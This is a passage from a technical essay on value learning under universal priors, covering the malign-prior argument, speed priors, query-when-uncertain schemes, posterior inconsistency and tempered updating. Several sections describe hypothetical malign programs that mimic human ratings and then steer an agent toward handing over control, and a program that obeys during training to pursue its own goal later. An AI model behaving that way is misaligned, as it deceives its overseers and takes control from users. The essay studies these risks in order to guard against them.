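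| Total | 700 bits | 600 bits |

With these numbers, the malign hypothesis is 2^100 times as probable as the intended one. If the agents' choices took 150 more bits to specify, the intended hypothesis would be 2^50 times as probable as the malign one. Nobody knows the real figures well enough to say which hypothesis is more probable, so the argument is a reason to expect malign hypotheses in the prior but does not establish how much of the probability they hold.

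Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, discusses a more careful comparison by Wei Dai. People in one universe, Predictoria, use the universal prior, while a civilisation in another, Adversaria, runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria. Both universes have the same laws but may start in different states. If pointing to one simulation takes about as many bits as pointing to the real Predictoria, each simulation is about as probable as the original, and the simulations together are far more probable than the original.

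This advantage is limited because, by Kraft's inequality, the weights of all the pointers to the simulations add up to at most one, however many simulations there are. In the example from the table, even an unlimited number of copies could save at most the 300 bits that the intended hypothesis uses to find the sensor.

Wyeth adds that a malign hypothesis has to specify when Adversaria will intervene. Only a few moments have short descriptions, so likely moments for an intervention become rarer as time passes. Each likely moment that passes without an intervention makes the hypothesis less probable. Wei Dai points out that Adversaria could stop its old simulations and start new ones from Predictoria's current state. Wyeth still expects Predictoria to learn eventually that it is not in such a simulation, but this could take many years because any of the first million moments takes only about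 20 bits to specify.

### From predictions to objectives

Xu briefly applies the argument to objectives. Christiano had suggested that people who were desperate enough might use the universal prior to construct a utility function that would control the entire future. Few decisions could matter more to agents in other universes, so Xu expects this utility function to represent the values of some simulated civilisation. If such civilisations bargained with one another and with humanity, it might still include some fraction of human values.

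Xu does not extend this to an agent that learns from a stream of ratings, so the following example is an inference. Suppose a travel assistant has a universal prior over utility programs, and one of these programs simulates a world with agents in it. The agents work out how the user would rate each ordinary journey, and the program returns matching utilities. But the program returns the highest possible utility for a plan that hands control of all bookings to unfamiliar software. After 1,000 ratings of ordinary journeys, the assistant has no evidence against this program.

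A complicated true objective makes the problem worse. If the true objective needs 10,000 bits and the malign program only 1,000, the malign program starts out 2^9,000 times as probable. A utility program also takes a history of the user's world as input. If it passes this history into the simulation, the agents can see whom they are dealing with instead of guessing. But an agent that already has a good model of people needs fewer bits to specify the true objective, which reduces the malign program's advantage.

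An objective may also be easier to subvert than a physical prediction. The agent will find out tomorrow if a program wrongly predicted rain, but it finds out that a program assigned the wrong utility to a plan only if someone who understands the plan rates it. Some plans prevent people from giving any more ratings. Suppose the malign program is 100 bits ahead of the true objective and people give the wrong answer 10% of the time. About 40 comparisons on which the two disagree would cancel the program's lead, but the agents inside the program can agree with people about every plan except the one they want.

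*How likely are malign priors over objectives*, an unfinished essay, discusses a similar claim, that reality corrects a mind's false predictions but not its choice of utility function. The essay argues that this claim is confused as a statement about machine learning, because training acts directly on behaviour and only indirectly on beliefs. It says that, at most, systems get more data about predictions than about utility, and that how much this matters depends on the prior. This is a fair criticism of the general claim, but under a universal prior the shortage of data about utility could matter a great deal.

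Predictions about people's judgements may be tested only after someone has acted on them, or never. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers a person who will think for a year in a sealed room, while others use a universal prior to predict immediately what the person will say at the end. The person's actual answer eventually tests the prediction, but the others may have acted on the prediction long before then. If they instead asked what the person would value after a thousand years of thought, they would never get an answer to test the prediction against.

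### Objections about the agents

The agents cannot see their program's output. For every program that outputs 1 when a certain event happens, there is an equally short one that outputs 0 when it happens, and the agents cannot tell from inside the simulated world which one is running. An agent who wants the next bit to be 1 therefore seems to have no reason to prefer one action to another.

The reply is that the agents don't need to know which way round their output will be read. If they encode the whole past record in some feature of their world, followed by the bit they want, the program that reads it the right way round will match the data, and the other will be ruled out at once. This adds about one bit to their hypothesis, and the intended hypothesis also has to specify how to interpret its sensor. It is harder to establish whether agents can control what any simple output rule records.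 A very simple rule might start recording long before life appears, or record changes faster than any machine could make them.

Xu answers that simple rules of this kind usually fail for the intended hypothesis too, since a record of our universe's first moments does not predict what someone types. A malign hypothesis only has to be simpler than other programs that predict equally well. It could also start reading at a much later step, because a program can specify some enormous numbers in few bits, so "start reading at step 10^100" may be hardly longer than "start reading at step 0".

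The agents would also need a great deal of computation to find out who uses the prior and what data those users have seen, and they might prefer to use it for something they value directly. Xu accepts that this could deter them, particularly if they needed a very exact simulation of history, but notes that they could use the same computation for many target universes and that some universes have far more computing power than others.

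Different civilisations would want different things, so their influence might cancel out. Xu replies that the prior falls exponentially with a hypothesis's length, so the simplest civilisation may have most of the influence over any given decision. If 100 civilisations had equal influence, each could act with 1% probability, or they could agree on a common aim. Cancellation might not help people anyway, because if malign hypotheses hold nearly all the probability, the average of their utilities for a plan need not be close to the utility people would give it.

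Xu observes that the agents would have no one to influence if every civilisation found the argument convincing and avoided universal priors. But this equilibrium fails if even a few civilisations have enormous computing power and start using them before they notice the problem.

### Incomputable and truncated priors

Another objection is that the universal prior is incomputable. The agents live inside a program, so they cannot calculate the prior or simulate anyone who does. They could simulate people who use a computable approximation, but their influence over the exact prior may not carry over to the approximation. People who need answers within a reasonable time would choose an approximation that favours fast programs, and a program that simulates an entire universe to predict one person's typing is extremely slow.

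Self-reference causes a further difficulty. Suppose the agents simulate a world whose inhabitants run an approximate universal prior, which runs the agents' own program. This inner copy runs more slowly because the agents' computer also has to simulate the world around the copy. By the time the copy reaches a decision, the agents have already made it, so they can't use the simulation to find out what to do next.

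Agents may not need an exact simulation. An expert on a panel of ten can guess what will persuade the government without simulating it. Simulated agents could likewise reason in general terms about which civilisations exist and how they make predictions. It is hard to judge whether this would be accurate enough, because the agents would have to match a long record bit for bit before they could deviate.

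The argument also applies to some computable priors. Truncating the universal prior to programs of at most L bits and T steps makes it computable, but if T is large enough, the class still includes universes that contain agents. In the discussion of Wyeth's essay, one commenter defends truncated priors by arguing that Solomonoff's error bound still holds for them. Another replies that the bound does not exclude programs with goals, because such programs predict well on average and can choose when to be wrong.

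A practical limit on T would exclude programs that simulate the whole history of a universe, including ours. The agent would then rely on faster programs that summarise, approximate or learn. The original argument about evolved civilisations does not apply directly to these programs, but a search through enough fast programs could still find one that plans and has its own goals.

### A special case of the simulation argument

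In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi (2024) thinks the emphasis on short programs is a distraction. He imagines a superintelligent oracle that always makes its best prediction. An alien civilisation demands territory from humanity. People ask the oracle whether their president will approve of the outcome in ten years if they go to war, and whether the president will approve if they give in.

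Ordinary evidence suggests that war would turn out better. But the oracle reasons that other civilisations could use few resources to simulate an oracle in this situation many times, so it is probably in a simulation. It estimates that the simulators are more likely to share the aliens' values than human ones. Simulators with the aliens' values would show the oracle a satisfied president if it recommended surrender and a dissatisfied one if it recommended war. The oracle therefore predicts that surrender will turn out better. Real oracles expect to be in simulations, and that is enough for the simulators to influence real decisions.

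Matolcsi identifies two mistakes in how people use the oracle. First, the oracle assigns a high probability to simulations in which only the oracle exists, but a farmer in the disputed territory has good reason to doubt that anyone would simulate a farmer for this purpose. Second, and more importantly, people ask for a probability when they care about expected value. If the chance of being in a simulation is 99%, but the decision matters a million times more outside one, the real case should count for about 10,000 times as much as the simulated one. The oracle should therefore advise people as if the aliens were real.

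This remedy works well if people already know what matters, but a value learner doesn't, because how much is at stake inside a simulation depends on the objective it is trying to learn. A malign utility program can assign outcomes inside the simulation the full range of utilities from 0 to 1. The agent could follow a fixed rule to ignore simulations, but its designers would then have to define "simulation" in terms that apply to arbitrary programs.

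Vanessa Kosoy, in a review published with Xu's essay, also argues that the problem does not depend on Solomonoff's prior. In her view, any agent could be vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, has hypotheses directly about its own observations, and can reason well enough about which civilisations exist. Such an agent has to explain why it sees the world from its particular point of view, and simulators would have a reason to make that point of view easy to specify.

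One reply to the review is that abstract arguments about simulations do not lead people to harm their families, because people care more directly about those they know than about whoever may have created the world. A designer could try to give an artificial agent similarly concrete motives, and have it stop whenever those motives conflict. Kosoy answers that an agent that stops at every small conflict would never do anything. If it tolerates small conflicts, it may dismiss a conflict with the true hypothesis as small, because it could consider the malign hypothesis astronomically more probable.

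Wyeth was originally sceptical because he thought that if the universal prior gives a high probability to being in a simulation, people should take that possibility seriously too. Wyeth changed position in part because the prior does not assume that a physical agent is doing the predicting. Under the prior, the data might come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so the intended hypothesis needs extra bits to specify a robot's sensor. Agents who care only about decision makers get most of this information without those extra bits. People who know that they are part of the universe they are predicting have no reason to be surprised that their data comes from a physical agent's sensor.

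But Wyeth sees many obstacles. Adversaria would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a lot of computing power. Its inhabitants would have to care about other universes and perhaps coordinate with rival civilisations they cannot simulate exactly. Predictoria would have to be computable and preferably simple, yet its predictor would have to be able to reason about Adversaria. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice, and is unsure whether the question is purely academic. *Malign Prior Arguments*, by abramdemski, lists an essay by Charlie Steiner titled "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal."

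### Penalising slow programs

A speed prior reduces the weight of programs that take a long time to run. In the version that Xu describes, a program pays for the logarithm of its running time as well as for its length. A program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps then has a weight proportional to

2^−(ℓ + log₂ t) = 2^−ℓ / t

Doubling a program's running time adds one bit to its penalty, which is small compared with the possible differences in length. Suppose an ordinary program for a person's ratings needs 1,000 bits and a billion steps, for a total penalty of 1,030 bits. A malign program of 600 bits that takes 10^60 steps has a total penalty of 799 bits, so it is still far more probable. If it takes 10^150 steps, its penalty rises to 1,098 bits and it becomes less probable than the ordinary program.

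A stronger penalty would exclude more simulated universes, but it would also penalize some reasonable objectives. "What the user would want after a year of careful thought" may be short to write, but a program that simulates the year takes a long time to run. A fast rule of thumb that fits the user's ratings could then outweigh it. A speed prior can therefore create a new kind of misspecification, in which the true objective is simple but gets too little weight because it is slow to evaluate.

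Xu reports an argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that fast programs could be malign too. The fastest way to solve a problem may be to search for a neural network that solves it and then use that network. Searching for an especially fast network could take more time than the network would save, so the program with the shortest total running time may use a network that wastes some computation. That network could use the spare computation to pursue a goal of its own. The argument shows that penalizing total running time does not remove every inefficient component, but it does not show that the wasted computation would usually serve a goal.

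Xu also suggests choosing the reference machine at random, for example by basing it on very precise historical data. Agents who could not predict the choice would lose the advantage of concentrating on machines that favour them. Xu guesses that they could otherwise concentrate on one machine in a million to a billion, which would make the advantage 20 to 30 bits. The method assumes that the historical data is difficult for the agents to reconstruct, and that civilisations favoured by different machines do not coordinate.

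Wyeth's diagnosis suggests a more direct change, which is to tell the agent in advance that it is a physical system receiving ratings from a particular person. The intended hypothesis would then no longer need extra bits to specify how to find the sensor. In the earlier table, this would shorten it by up to 300 bits and put it ahead. But the designers would have to express these facts in a form that every hypothesis could use, which is difficult for the same reasons as giving utility programs a readable model of the world.

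### Asking when the leading hypotheses disagree

An agent can also avoid relying on any single hypothesis. Suppose it tries to imitate a person and keeps a set of leading hypotheses about what the person would do. Let πᵢ(a) be the probability of action a under hypothesis i. The agent takes each action itself with probability

q(a) = minᵢ πᵢ(a)

where the minimum is over the leading hypotheses. With the remaining probability, 1 − Σ q(a), it asks the person to act instead, and it learns from what the person does.

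For the travel assistant, suppose the leading set contains only the true hypothesis and a malign one.

| Action | True hypothesis | Malign hypothesis | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the nine o'clock train | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Book the six o'clock train | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Hand over the user's account | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| Ask the user | – | – | 45% |

The assistant never hands over the account, no matter how much more probable the malign hypothesis is. As long as the true hypothesis is in the leading set, the assistant is no more likely to take any given action on its own than the user is. The same holds for sequences of actions, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If the user has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a particular disaster, the assistant has at most that chance of causing it on its own.

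If the user books trains as the true hypothesis predicts, each answer also favours that hypothesis by about 0.86 bits on average. About 116 answers would cancel a lead of 100 bits.

The guarantee requires the true hypothesis to be in the class and to stay in the leading set. If the malign hypothesis starts out 2^100 times as probable as the true one, the set has to include hypotheses that are only 2^−100 times as probable as the malign one, and it will then include many others. Suppose that 20 extra bits can specify which of a million moments the simulated agents wait for. Each of these million variants is still 2^80 times as probable as the true hypothesis, and each can force the assistant to ask at a different moment.

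An agent therefore has to choose between making some mistakes and asking many questions. With error-free feedback and a prior probability of 2^−K on the truth, an agent that follows the weighted majority of hypotheses makes at most K mistakes. An agent that acts only when all hypotheses with at least that prior agree makes no mistakes, but it may have to ask almost 2^K questions, because each question may eliminate only one hypothesis. For K = 20, that is up to about a million questions instead of up to 20 mistakes. The agent that asks questions also needs a safe way to wait for answers and a person who knows what to do.

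The dispute over such guarantees centres on realizability. Defenders argue that if the agent's real tasks come from the same distribution as its training tasks, a malign program cannot detect when training has ended, so it has no special moment at which to deviate. Sceptics reply that a capable system would notice differences between training and real use, such as a later date or much more money at stake.

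Sceptics also compare two programs that plan equally well and differ only in their goals. One has a human objective that takes 10,000 bits to specify. The other has a 50-bit goal of its own, and obeys people during training because it expects this to help it later. Both fit the training data, but the second is 9,950 bits shorter. A training method that produces only one program would tend to select the shorter one, leaving no second hypothesis to disagree with it.

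If the human objective is in the class, an agent that keeps the whole leading set could still compare it with the other hypotheses. But to include it, the leading set would have to extend at least 9,950 bits below the most probable hypothesis. Even if a tiny fraction of the programs in that range disagreed at different moments, the agent would ask more questions than any person could answer.

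## When more data does not correct the posterior, and tempered updating

An agent with a broad prior can fail to learn the truth from unlimited feedback even if none of its hypotheses contains agents with goals of their own. Statisticians call a posterior consistent at a given truth if the probability it assigns to every neighbourhood of that truth approaches one as the data grow. Consistency depends on the truth as well as the prior, so the same prior may produce a posterior that is consistent at one objective and inconsistent at another.

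### Where positive weight is enough

Joseph Doob published a theorem in the late 1940s guaranteeing that a Bayesian agent converges to the truth, except perhaps on a set of hypotheses with prior probability zero. The modern statement in *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) assumes that nature draws the truth from the prior, that the observations are independent once the truth is fixed, and that any two hypotheses predict different data. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) warns that the set of exceptions can be very large when a hypothesis has infinitely many parameters, even if the prior seems well chosen.

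A universal prior gives every computable objective positive weight, so none of them can belong to a set with prior probability zero. If the true objective is computable, the feedback model is correct, and the data can distinguish that objective from every other, the posterior converges to it. *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (Bariletto and Walker, 2025) uses the same argument for any hypothesis with positive weight.

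However, the true objective may not be computable. It might depend on the exact rate at which a traveller trades minutes for money, and most real numbers are not computable. Programs can approximate that rate as closely as we like, so the prior puts weight on every neighbourhood of the true objective but none on the objective itself. Statisticians say that such an objective is in the prior's support.

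If there are only finitely many possible observations, the posterior is consistent exactly at the truths in the prior's support, according to *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification*. For example, a user who always chooses between the same two trains is like a coin with an unknown bias, and an agent that sees enough choices will learn the bias if its prior puts some weight near the true value. With infinitely many possible observations, the posterior can be inconsistent even at a truth in the prior's support.

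### A prior that surrounds the truth and still misses it

David Freedman proved this in 1963. He took a simple distribution over the positive integers as the truth and built a prior with positive weight in every neighbourhood of it, yet the posterior converges to a different distribution (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986, *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*). *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2016) describes a related construction of Freedman's from 1965, which the following example adapts with invented numbers.

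A person repeatedly chooses from an infinite list and picks option n with probability 2^−n. Half of the agent's prior is on a "steep" hypothesis, under which the probability of option n is 2/3^n. The other half is on "gap" hypotheses. Under gap k, the person never picks option k, and the other probabilities are slightly higher than the true ones to compensate. Gap k differs from the truth by at most 2^−k in the probability of any event, so every neighbourhood of the truth contains gap hypotheses.

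The first time the person picks option k, gap k is ruled out. After 1,000 choices, the person has almost certainly picked each of options 1 to 7, so only later gaps remain. No single choice can rule out the steep hypothesis, but its probability relative to the truth falls by a factor of 9/8 per choice on average, or about e^118 over 1,000 choices.

The outcome depends on how quickly the prior weights of the gap hypotheses fall. If the weight of gap k is proportional to e^(−4^k), gap 8 starts with a weight below e^−65,000. The steep hypothesis is then far ahead, and its lead keeps growing. If the weights fall only as 1/k², the surviving gaps easily outweigh the steep hypothesis and the posterior moves towards the truth. A universal prior behaves like the second case, because specifying k takes at most about 2 log₂ k bits, which lowers the weight by a factor of at most about k².

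Freedman also proved that consistent pairs of a prior and a truth are rare in a topological sense. The result covers every possible prior, including many that nobody would choose. Kleijn concludes only that a usable guarantee needs a further condition on the prior.

Diaconis and Freedman (1986) wanted an example of inconsistency with a prior that people might actually use. In their example, a statistician estimates a quantity from repeated measurements whose errors have an unknown, symmetric distribution. The prior for this distribution is a Dirichlet process, a standard random distribution centred on an initial guess. The guess here is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. For some true error distributions with three peaks, the estimate ends up near one of two wrong values, one on each side of the true value, with a probability of about one half for each. The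 mean or median of the measurements would have given the right value. In *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, Diaconis and Freedman (1998) studied predictions from a long list of yes-or-no features. The estimates were consistent with a bell-shaped prior on the unknown function but usually inconsistent with flat priors.

Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, describes a mistake he came across as a reviewer. An analyst has an initial guess about a distribution, gives it the weight of α observations, and learns α from the data. Measurements on a continuous scale never repeat. Under a Dirichlet process, the absence of repeats is evidence for a large α, so more data can increase the weight on the initial guess. The result depends on how quickly the prior for α falls off at large values.

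| Prior for α | Where the posterior ends up |
|---|---|
| Half-normal (falls fastest) | The truth |
| Exponential with rate 1 | A blend of 68% truth and 32% initial guess |
| Half-Cauchy (falls slowest) | The initial guess |

All three priors have full support if the initial guess does. With the half-Cauchy prior, the analyst collects unlimited data and becomes certain of the guess.

### Schwartz's condition and the size of the class

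In 1965, Lorraine Schwartz published a condition that rules out many of these failures. Let P_u be the distribution of feedback under objective u, and u* the true objective. The prior must satisfy

P( { v : D(P_u* ‖ P_v) < δ } ) > 0 for every δ > 0

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The gap hypotheses do not help to meet this condition. Each gives probability zero to something that happens, so its divergence from the truth is infinite.

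Schwartz also required statistical tests that can distinguish the truth from hypotheses outside a neighbourhood of it. The posterior probability of those hypotheses is their weighted likelihood divided by that of the whole class. The tests ensure that the numerator shrinks exponentially compared with the likelihood of the truth, and the condition on the prior ensures that the denominator does not. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) notes that Schwartz's guarantee has the advantage over Doob's theorem of holding at every truth that meets the conditions.

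A universal prior meets the condition on the prior for many objectives that no program computes exactly. Under the Boltzmann model, a program that computes every utility to within ε gives the probability of every choice to within a factor of e^(2βε). The divergence is then at most 2βε, or 0.02 nats for β = 10 and ε = 0.001. So the condition holds if programs can approximate the true utilities to any accuracy, as they can with the traveller's exchange rate.

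Schwartz's condition alone guarantees only weak closeness, meaning that the posterior gets the long-run average of any fixed, continuous quantity right. Andrew Barron showed in 1988 that the posterior can still favour densities very different from the true one. In his example, which Bariletto and Walker set out in full, the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half of the prior is on a family of smooth densities that includes the truth. The other half is on "memorising" densities, each of which divides the interval into 2N² equal pieces, for some whole number N, and equals 2 on half of them and 0 on the rest. The total prior weight on the densities for each N is proportional to 1/N².

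If N is large, a random memorising density covers all n data points with probability about 2^−n. If it does, the data are 2^n times as probable under it as under the truth. The two factors cancel, so the memorising densities keep a total weight of about 1/n, which comes from the values of N that are large enough. The prior gives the smooth densities near the truth so little weight that they contribute only about e^(−2√n). For n = 100, the two contributions are roughly 0.01 and 2 × 10^−9, a ratio of about five million to one in favour of memorising.

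Barron, Mark Schervish and Larry Wasserman ruled out such cases in 1999 by limiting the size of the class. For each n, all but an exponentially small share of the prior must lie on a part of the class that a limited number of functions can cover. The logarithm of that number may grow only as a small multiple of n. Choi and Ramamoorthi (2008), in *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions*, compare this with a simpler condition due to Stephen Walker. It divides the class into small pieces A₁, A₂ and so on, and requires that

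Σ √P(Aᵢ) < ∞

A universal prior fails Walker's test when the possible feedback is rich enough. Suppose there is an infinite computable list of hypotheses that are all far apart, so that each needs its own piece. Specifying hypothesis number m takes at most about 2 log₂ m bits, so its weight is at least of order 1/m². The square roots of these weights are then at least of order 1/m, and their sum is infinite.

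A posterior can be consistent even when a sufficient condition for consistency fails. Bariletto and Walker note that Barron's example is the only known case of such inconsistency under Schwartz's condition, and that his prior is consistent at every truth except the uniform distribution it targets. They prove that, for a broad class of models, this inconsistency requires a prior closely matched to the unknown truth. An agent with a universal prior and a correct feedback model is therefore unlikely to run into this problem by accident, and a wrong feedback model is a more realistic danger.

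### A wrong noise model

Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, proved that a posterior can keep most of its weight on bad hypotheses no matter how much data arrives, even though the class contains a much better one. The bad hypotheses with the most weight keep changing. The classification problem in that proof was artificial, so Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, looked for the same effect in ordinary linear regression.

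In their main experiment, a Bayesian learner predicts a number Y from up to 50 inputs, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. Only four inputs matter:

Y = 0.1 (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) + noise

The learner averages over models that use the first p inputs, for every p from 0 to 50, with a prior that favours small p. All the models assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere. This is true in the control condition, where the variance is 1/40. In the other condition, each observation has an independent 50% chance that all its inputs and Y are exactly zero. Otherwise, the inputs and Y are generated as before but with a noise variance of 1/20, so the average noise variance is still 1/40.

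The class contains the correct formula in both conditions, and the exact observations lie on the line the learner is trying to find. Ordinary Bayesian updating worked very well in the control condition. In the condition with exact observations, it put most of its weight on models with many irrelevant inputs. Its expected squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis for the first 100 observations, and it recovered only with much more data. Allowing 100 inputs instead of 50 delayed the recovery further but did no harm in the control condition.

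The failure comes from averaging over hypotheses. A mixture can represent noise that is absent at some points and large at others, which no single hypothesis can do. Hypotheses with different coefficients make the same prediction when all the inputs are zero and different predictions elsewhere, so averaging them gives a prediction that is more spread out at nonzero inputs, where the noise is. Grünwald and van Ommen call the result hypercompression, meaning that the mixture assigns the data a higher probability than the best single hypothesis does, although most hypotheses in the mixture are worse than that one.

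A value learner could have the same problem if people judge easy cases reliably and hard ones erratically, but the agent assumes the same β for all cases. Guarantees about how well the mixture predicts people's feedback would still hold, but the agent could predict that well by spreading its belief over many wrong objectives, and then act on their average.

Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the design to cause trouble, and say that whether real data behave this way needs further study. The effect was smaller when the easy observations were close to zero rather than exactly zero. With one prior from the earlier literature, ordinary updating did quite well until they increased the share of easy observations.

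### Giving the data less weight

Their remedy is the tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

P_η(u | D) = P(D | u)^η P(u) / Σᵥ P(D | v)^η P(v)

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the agent never learns. Lowering β in the Boltzmann model changes the predictions under each objective, while tempering leaves those predictions unchanged and gives every observation less weight.

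For the person who picked A in 240 of 400 choices, the table compares the ordinary posterior odds with the odds for η = ½.

| Comparison after 400 choices | η = 1 | η = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 40% hypothesis against 80% hypothesis, equal at the start | 12,000 to 1 | 111 to 1 |
| True 60% hypothesis, starting at one in a million, against 40% hypothesis | More than 200 million to 1 | 22 to 1 |

Tempering makes the agent less confident in the wrong hypothesis, but it also makes the true one gain probability more slowly. When the agent compares two fixed hypotheses, η = ½ doubles the data it needs. The slowdown is smaller if the agent can choose questions that split the remaining probability evenly. With a 10% error rate and η = ½, a correct answer multiplies the probability of the truth by 1.5 and a wrong one halves it. The average gain is 0.43 bits per comparison, compared with 0.53 without tempering,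 so learning a 10,000-bit objective takes about 23,000 comparisons instead of 19,000.

### Why an exponent below one helps

Suppose the class contains the true hypothesis, which generates the data, and let r be the probability of an observation under a wrong hypothesis divided by its probability under the truth. The average of r is one, or less if the wrong hypothesis assigns probability to observations that never occur. With ordinary updating, a large set of wrong hypotheses can therefore keep its total weight on average, as the memorising densities do. But the average of r^η is below one whenever η is below one and the two hypotheses predict different data, so the tempered weight of a wrong hypothesis shrinks exponentially on average. Since the prior weights sum to at most one, the total tempered weight of any set of hypotheses that all differ from the truth by some minimum amount also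 shrinks exponentially on average, however many there are.

In Barron's example, r is either 2 or 0 with equal probability, so r averages 1 but √r averages 0.71. After 100 observations with η = ½, the memorising densities have an average total weight of at most 0.71^100, or about 10^−15. The smooth densities near the truth keep roughly e^−14, or 7 × 10^−7, so they now outweigh the memorising densities by almost a billion to one.

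*Semiparametric inference using fractional posteriors* (2023) credits Stephen Walker and Nils Hjort with the consistency result in 2001 and Tong Zhang with rates of convergence in 2006. Neither needs a limit on the size of the class. Bhattacharya, Pati and Yang (2016), in *Bayesian fractional posteriors*, extended the theory to wrong models and to data that are not independent. One of their inequalities gives a simple bound for a universal prior. If the true objective has a prior weight of at least 2^−K, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

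average divergence per observation ≤ ( K ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / ( (1 − η) n )

The average is over the tempered posterior, and the divergence is −ln(average of r^η) / (1 − η), a relative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For the traveller with the twenty-bit objective, whose prior weight was 1/1,441, the bound after 1,000 choices with δ = 1% is 0.024 nats for η = ½ and 0.12 nats for η = 0.9. It grows without limit as η approaches one. A very small η also slows learning, because a tempered posterior typically learns at the rate of an ordinary one with about ηn observations (*Bayesian nonparametric statistics, St-Flour lecture notes*, 2024).

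This argument compares wrong hypotheses with the truth. If the truth is missing from the class, the comparison has to be with the nearest hypothesis, and an exponent just below one may not be low enough. For the person who picks A 60% of the time, the nearest hypothesis is 40%. The average of r^η for the 80% hypothesis is then

0.6 × 2^η + 0.4 × 3^−η

This quantity is 1.33 for η = 1 and 1.08 for η = ½. It falls below one only when η is less than about 0.06. With η = 0.05, the odds after 400 choices are 1.6 to 1, which much better reflects how little evidence the data provide about two wrong hypotheses. If the class contained every mixture of its members, any η below one should be enough under weak conditions. In this example, the mixtures would include the true frequency of 60%.

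### SafeBayes and the coarsened posterior

The right exponent depends on how wrong the model is, which the designer does not know. Grünwald and van Ommen estimate it with an algorithm called SafeBayes. It tries a grid of exponents, in their main experiment 25 values from 1 down to 1/256. For each one it goes through the data in order, calculates the tempered posterior from the observations so far, and scores the next observation x by

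Σᵤ P_η(u | D) ( −ln P(x | u) )

Each score is the expected loss from predicting with a single hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior. The algorithm adds up the scores and picks the exponent with the lowest total.

A standard Bayesian would score the prediction of the whole mixture, −ln Σᵤ P_η(u | D) P(x | u). In the experiments, choosing the exponent by this score gave values close to one and did not fix the problem, because the score favors the kind of mixture that caused it. Suppose two equally probable hypotheses give the next answer probabilities of 90% and 10%. The mixture's loss is 0.69, while the average loss of a single hypothesis is 1.20. The two scores are close only when the hypotheses with most of the weight make similar predictions, so SafeBayes lowers the exponent when the ordinary posterior is spread over hypotheses whose predictions differ.

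In the regression with the exact observations, SafeBayes needed about twice as much data as in the control condition to reach the same accuracy, which is about the best one could expect, since half of the observations carried almost no information. In the control condition, it did slightly worse than ordinary updating. The proof that SafeBayes finds the best hypothesis is more limited than these results, because it assumes a fixed limit on how many times more probable any observation can be under one hypothesis than under another, and it applies to an average of the posteriors at all sample sizes so far.

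Miller and Dunson (2015) arrive at tempering differently in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*. Their coarsened posterior conditions on the event that data from the model would have come close to the observed frequencies, rather than on the exact data. If relative entropy (another name for the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures closeness, raising the likelihood to a power approximates this posterior well.

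The designer therefore has to specify how wrong the model might be. In the example with two wrong hypotheses, the 40% hypothesis diverged from the truth by 0.081 nats and the other by 0.105. If the designer sets a fixed tolerance of 0.11 nats, both hypotheses remain acceptable even with unlimited data, and their odds stay at the prior value. With a tolerance of 0.09, only the 40% hypothesis remains acceptable, and the agent becomes certain of the reversed preference.

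### What tempering does not change

Tempering does not change the relative odds of two objectives that give the data the same probability, because their likelihood ratio is one, and one raised to any power is still one. For the traveller who loves sleeping cars but has never been offered one, the odds remain 8 to 1 against the true objective. Tempering also cannot help an agent decide whether its goal is the reward signal or the state of the world while both predict the same readings.

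When the data do distinguish the hypotheses, tempering makes mistakes in the prior harder to correct. With η = ½, overcoming a given difference in program length takes twice as much evidence as with ordinary updating. A malign program that starts 100 bits ahead of the true objective would lose its lead after about 80 comparisons on which the two disagree, instead of 40. An unfortunate choice of reference machine also takes twice as much evidence to overcome.

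Tempering also does not correct systematic errors in feedback. If every answer reflects what people approve of, even where that differs from what is good for them, each answer still moves the odds toward the wrong objective, but by a smaller amount. With η = ½, an agent that receives twice as many such answers becomes as sure of the wrong objective as it would have been without tempering.

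## Choosing actions under a broad posterior

Even if an agent with a broad prior learns to give the true objective a substantial share of its posterior, it may not choose the best action under that objective. Dewey's value learner chooses the action with the highest average utility across all its objectives, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The true objective therefore influences the choice, but the others can outweigh it.

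### Outvoting the true objective

Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, argues that a weighted average of objectives that are each slightly wrong is just another objective that is slightly wrong. If optimising any one of them hard is dangerous, it is unclear why optimising their average should be safe. Suppose an agent is choosing between two plans:

| Objective | Probability | Plan X | Plan Y |
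|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective A | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Wrong objective B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| True objective | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Weighted average | | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The agent picks X, even though X is worthless under the true objective and Y is good under all three. The true objective's probability of 0.2 only sets the rate at which the agent trades that objective off against the others, and does not guarantee it a fifth of the outcome.

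If all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the true objective has probability w, the other objectives can add at most 1 − w to a plan's advantage. Measured by the true objective, the agent's choice can therefore fall short of the best plan by at most

(1 − w) / w

This limit is 0.11 at w = 0.9 and 4 at w = 0.2. A limit of 4 rules out nothing, because only a weight above one half rules out a total loss. At the traveller's prior weight of 1/1,441, the agent would accept the worst outcome under the true objective for an average gain of about 0.0007 under the others.

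Uncertainty does not always lead to compromise either. Demski considers an agent that gives equal probability to wanting paperclips and wanting staples. It could make an object that serves as both. But if each such object needs more than twice as much metal as a paperclip, making only paperclips has higher expected utility, and the agent ignores staples.

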